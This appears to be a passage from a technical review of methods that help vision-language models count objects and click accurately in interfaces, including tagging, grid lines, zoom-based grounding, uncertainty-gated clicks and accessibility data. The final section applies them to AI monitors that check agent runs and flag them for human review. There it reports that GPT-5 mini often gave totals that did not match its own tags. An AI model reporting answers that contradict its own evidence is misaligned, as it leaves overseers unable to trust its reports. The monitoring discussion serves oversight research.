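Pointing might also help when a familiar thing has an unusual number of parts. Vo and colleagues gave their altered pictures to three small models that can point. These models pointed only about half the time, but they answered 36% of the counting questions correctly, well ahead of the larger commercial models.

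### Marking tools for models without the training

*Give the Model a Finger* describes an attempt to get the same benefit without training. Nine models could place numbered tags on a picture, look at the result and add more tags before answering. The table compares this method with answering directly on 50 pictures of up to 60 dots and 90 photographs of two to ten objects. The first column gives each model's typical pointing error in pixels, scaled to an image 1,080 pixels high.

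| Model | Typical miss | Dots: direct | Dots: tags | Photographs: direct | Photographs: tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2 pixels | 100% | 94% | 89% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 6 pixels | 36% | 50% | 71% | 71% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 9 pixels | 48% | 36% | 66% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 pixels | 96% | 96% | 92% | 90% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13 pixels | 52% | 38% | 62% | 58% |
| Grok 4.5 | 32 pixels | 54% | 28% | 59% | 68% |
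| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 pixels | 72% | 62% | 74% | 82% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37 pixels | 66% | 50% | 74% | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini | 44 pixels | 48% | 18% | 67% | 66% |

Because there were so few pictures, only six of the 18 changes are statistically clear. Two are gains, for Flash-Lite on dots and Qwen3-VL-32B on photographs. The other four are losses, all on dots. On a third set, photographs with 8 to 80 objects, tags made no clear difference to any model.

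Flash-Lite, the model that came to count fifty dots exactly, did not usually perform that well. With tags and a cropping tool, the largest number it could count with at least 80% accuracy rose from 7 to 20. Asking it to think step by step, without tools, raised its accuracy on dots from 36% to 58%, more than tags did.

Models that point badly have little to gain from tagging objects, because a tag that lands 44 pixels away may sit on the wrong object or on none. In a list with rows 40 pixels high, it would be in the wrong row. The two strongest Gemini models point more precisely, but they already count these dots almost perfectly.

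Models also rarely fixed their tags after seeing them. Flash-Lite placed a second round of tags in 17% of its attempts. In a separate comparison, asking it to check its tags lowered its accuracy from 45.5% to 39.9%, because it tended to guess a new total instead of looking again.

### Lines drawn on the picture

A simpler remedy is to draw on the picture before the model sees it. The method in *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* adds three horizontal lines, numbers the four bands they create, and tells the model to scan the bands in order. On flat drawings of 10 to 20 objects, GPT-4o's counting accuracy rose from 12.0% to 38.8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose only from 8.5% to 10.7%.

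Qwen2.5-VL improved most, from 5.8% to 40.8%, but probably not by counting better in every case. It was right 45% to 77% of the time with 12, 16 or 20 objects, and only 10% to 13% of the time with 14 or 18. The first three numbers are multiples of four, so the model may have assumed that all four bands held the same number of objects. (Its 41% with ten objects doesn't fit this explanation.)

Most of the gain came from numbering the bands. On a subset of the drawings, GPT-4o scored 17% with no lines, 19% with unnumbered lines and 32% with numbered ones. Vertical lines and a full grid barely affected counting, though they did help GPT-4o find a target among distractors. On photographs, GPT-4o improved only from 30% to 36%, and Qwen2.5-VL got slightly worse.

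These models are now old. The best recent evidence is one comparison in *Give the Model a Finger*, in which adding a coordinate grid to the tags raised Flash-Lite's accuracy by about six points. Numbering the rows of a file list would take almost no effort, so it is worth trying on a monitor, but the gain may be smaller than for scattered shapes because the list is already arranged in rows.

### Zooming in

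*VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with and without a cropping tool. Its 300 questions are about small details in crowded pictures, such as the title of one book on a full shelf. For nearly all the questions, the relevant region covers at most 1% of the picture.

Without the cropping tool, no model scored above 18%. With it, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 16.3% to 56.0%, close to the 63% that people reached by majority vote. GPT-5.4 rose from 14.3% to 31.2% and Qwen3.5-Plus only from 15.0% to 22.1%. More crops didn't mean better answers, since GPT-5.4 made 11 per question and Gemini fewer than four.

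In a control, the tool returned black rectangles instead of crops, which confirmed that success depended on what the crops showed. But Chen and colleagues chose details that nobody could make out at a glance, so gains on ordinary pictures should be smaller. Under the criteria in *$R^2$* (2026), a crop is necessary only if it reveals a relevant detail that was hard to make out before, and a correct answer doesn't prove that the crop helped.

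Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGround*, apply zooming to clicks. Their method needs no training and works as follows:

1. The model reads the whole screenshot and gives a first click and a box around the target.
2. Software crops the screenshot around that click and enlarges the crop to suit the target's size. The model then clicks again.
3. In a separate attempt, the model clicks within a crop of fixed size.
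4. If the two attempts disagree, software circles each click in red and asks the model whether the circle is on the right element. It keeps the click with the higher probability of "yes". If that probability is below 99%, the software crosses out the spot and the model tries again.

The enlargement in step 2 is

$$k = \frac{3 \times 32}{s},$$

limited to between 1 and 4, where $s$ is the target's shorter side in pixels. Each token in Qwen3-VL covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, so the formula makes the target about three tokens wide. An icon of 24 pixels is less than one token wide, and the software enlarges it fourfold.

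On ScreenSpot-Pro, AdaGround raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B from 51.3% to 66.2% and that of Qwen3-VL-32B from 55.3% to 75.9%. Most of the improvement came from zooming itself, since the fixed crop alone reached 63.5% and 73.9%. On OSWorld-G, AdaGround raised accuracy by 11.3 and 7.4 points. It made no significant difference on ScreenSpot-v2, where a typical target is 85 pixels across instead of 24.

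Zooming can also remove the information that identifies a target. A spreadsheet cell is defined by its column and row headers, which a tight crop cuts off. AdaGround locates the two headers separately and combines their positions. This found a few cells that zooming had missed, although the model's first answer on the whole screen would have done as well. In the list of nine files, a close crop of the delete icons could leave out the file names.

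The method often fails to notice that a target isn't on the screen. OSWorld-G has 54 instructions with a missing target, of which the smaller model recognised 15 and the larger one 8. The same model also makes the click and checks it in step 4, so a wrong element that looks right to the model can pass.

Code can measure distances exactly, but the measurement will be wrong if the model picks the wrong points. Grok 4.7, for example, apparently measured a label instead of a protein spot. Code is therefore most useful when a model can already find the right objects.

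### Holding back uncertain clicks

Wang, Fan and Wang (2026), in *SafeGround*, try to predict which clicks are wrong. Their software asks a model for ten clicks on the same target, with some randomness, and groups nearby clicks into regions. It then calculates how widely the clicks are spread. The main part of the score is

$$1 - \sum_i p_i^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the weight of region $i$ as a share of the total. The result is 0 if all the clicks fall in one region and 0.5 if two regions have equal weight. The other parts measure how close the top two regions are and how evenly the weight is spread over all of them.

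Next, the developer needs a threshold. For this, the model clicks on a calibration set, a collection of screens with known targets. Each possible threshold accepts some number $n$ of these clicks, of which $X$ are wrong. Because $X/n$ could be low by luck, SafeGround uses a cautious estimate, the largest error rate $R$ for which

$$P\big(\text{Bin}(n,R) \le X\big) \ge 0.05.$$

Here $\text{Bin}(n,R)$ is the number of errors in $n$ independent clicks with error rate $R$. For example, if 10 of 100 accepted clicks are wrong, the estimate is about 16%. The developer sets a maximum error rate, and SafeGround picks the highest threshold whose estimate doesn't exceed that maximum. In use, a click goes ahead if its spread is at or below the threshold. Otherwise the software stops or passes the task to a stronger model.

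On ScreenSpot-Pro, the open model Holo1.5-7B scored 52.41% alone and Gemini 3 Pro scored 53.28%. The two together scored 58.66% when Gemini handled the uncertain cases, with a limit of 34%. Since the combination beat both models, they must fail on partly different screens.

A limit of 34% means that up to about a third of the accepted clicks may be wrong. That is far too many for a payment button, but the models often couldn't meet stricter limits, and one of the six couldn't meet any limit below 46%. The spread is an imperfect signal, since a wrong click had a larger spread than a right one only 63% to 82% of the time, depending on the model. Models often repeat their click errors, and ten clicks on the same wrong button have a small spread, which makes the model look certain.

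Strict limits also need a lot of data. To guarantee an error rate below 1%, a developer would need about 300 accepted calibration clicks with no mistakes. The calibration set in the test with Gemini had only about 316 clicks in total.

The guarantee depends on future screens resembling the calibration set. They did in the experiments, because Wang and colleagues randomly split one benchmark into calibration and test screens. A developer loses the guarantee if the agent is used on a different program or the program's layout changes. The limit also applies to the average over all accepted clicks, so the agent could meet it and still keep failing on one kind of screen.

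### Reading the interface instead of the pixels

Many programs describe their controls in a form that screen readers for blind people can use. This accessibility data may include a button's name, its position, whether it is enabled, and an action that presses it. An agent can use this action to press the button without having to work out where to click.

TACTILE, the software by Liu and colleagues, first uses accessibility data. If that is missing, it uses text recognition to find words and their positions, and if neither helps, it uses the screenshot. After each action, it checks for a change, such as a closed dialog box or a new list entry.

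With TACTILE, OpenAI's agent Codex completed 50.0% of a set of Mac tasks, up from 41.1%. Its success rate rose from 45.2% to 55.3% where programs provided good accessibility data, and from 27.8% to 33.3% where the data was limited.

Liu and colleagues also report gains of 2 to 11 points for four agents on 96 tasks, but these are upper limits. They compared a single run without TACTILE with the best result for each task from three settings, one of which was that same run. The combined score therefore could not be lower, and the extra attempts would probably raise it even if TACTILE were useless.

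Accessibility data leaves out much of what people see. A video editor's timeline, a drawing canvas or a remote desktop may appear as one large object with nothing inside it. Some buttons have no name, and some data is out of date, which can mislead an agent just as an old screenshot can. TACTILE also shortens the list of controls, which reached 468 entries in one Zoom window, and may drop a control that the agent needs later.

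In the nine-file example, good accessibility data would list nine rows with their names, so ordinary code could count them without error. It would also tie each delete button to its row. The data would include a flag's colour only if the program's developers had labelled it. Otherwise, the agent would still have to match flags to files by sight.

### Costs for an agent and for a monitor

| Remedy | Extra cost | Better suited to |
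|---|---|---|
| Pointing | Training, then a line of text per object | Monitor |
| Numbered lines | Almost none | Monitor |
| One fixed crop | Roughly two to three times the image tokens | Both |
| AdaGround | 6 to 12 times the image tokens | Agent, for small targets |
| SafeGround | Ten clicks instead of one, plus a stronger model for uncertain cases | Agent, before risky clicks |
| Accessibility data | Less than a second per reading in one recorded task | Both |

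An agent repeats this extra computation at every step. Qwen3-VL needs about 2,000 tokens for a 1920 by 1080 pixel screenshot. At AdaGround's rates, a run of 200 clicks would take 2.4 to 4.9 million image tokens instead of 0.4 million. It would make more sense to crop once when a target is small, and to save repeated clicks and second models for actions that the agent can't undo.

A monitor that judges only a few screenshots per run can spend more on each, and it has more use for evidence that someone else can check. If it tags every file it counts, a person or a simple program can find any row it skipped. The tags are informative only if the answer depends on them. When the software in *Give the Model a Finger* secretly removed a tag, Gemini 3.7 Flash replaced it 84% of the time. GPT-5 mini did so 33% of the time and often gave a total that didn't match its tags. Placing tags one at a time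 cost 12 to 15 times as much and didn't make the final counts more accurate.

The monitor in *EVIDENT* writes down what each screenshot shows before judging the run. This approach works well with these remedies because the monitor can crop or mark the screen while it collects the evidence. Extra reasoning without another look at the picture helps perception much less.

Accessibility data gives a monitor evidence that doesn't depend on its vision. If the monitor counts seven files in the screenshot but the data lists six, it can flag the run for a person to review. This works best when the agent relied on screenshots, because an agent and a monitor that use the same faulty data can make the same mistake.

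None of these studies measured false passes, so it is unknown how many a monitor would avoid. They also didn't test the leading models of late 2026, which have less room to improve. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, with partial credit. Zooming should still help such models when a detail is too small to make out in the full screenshot.
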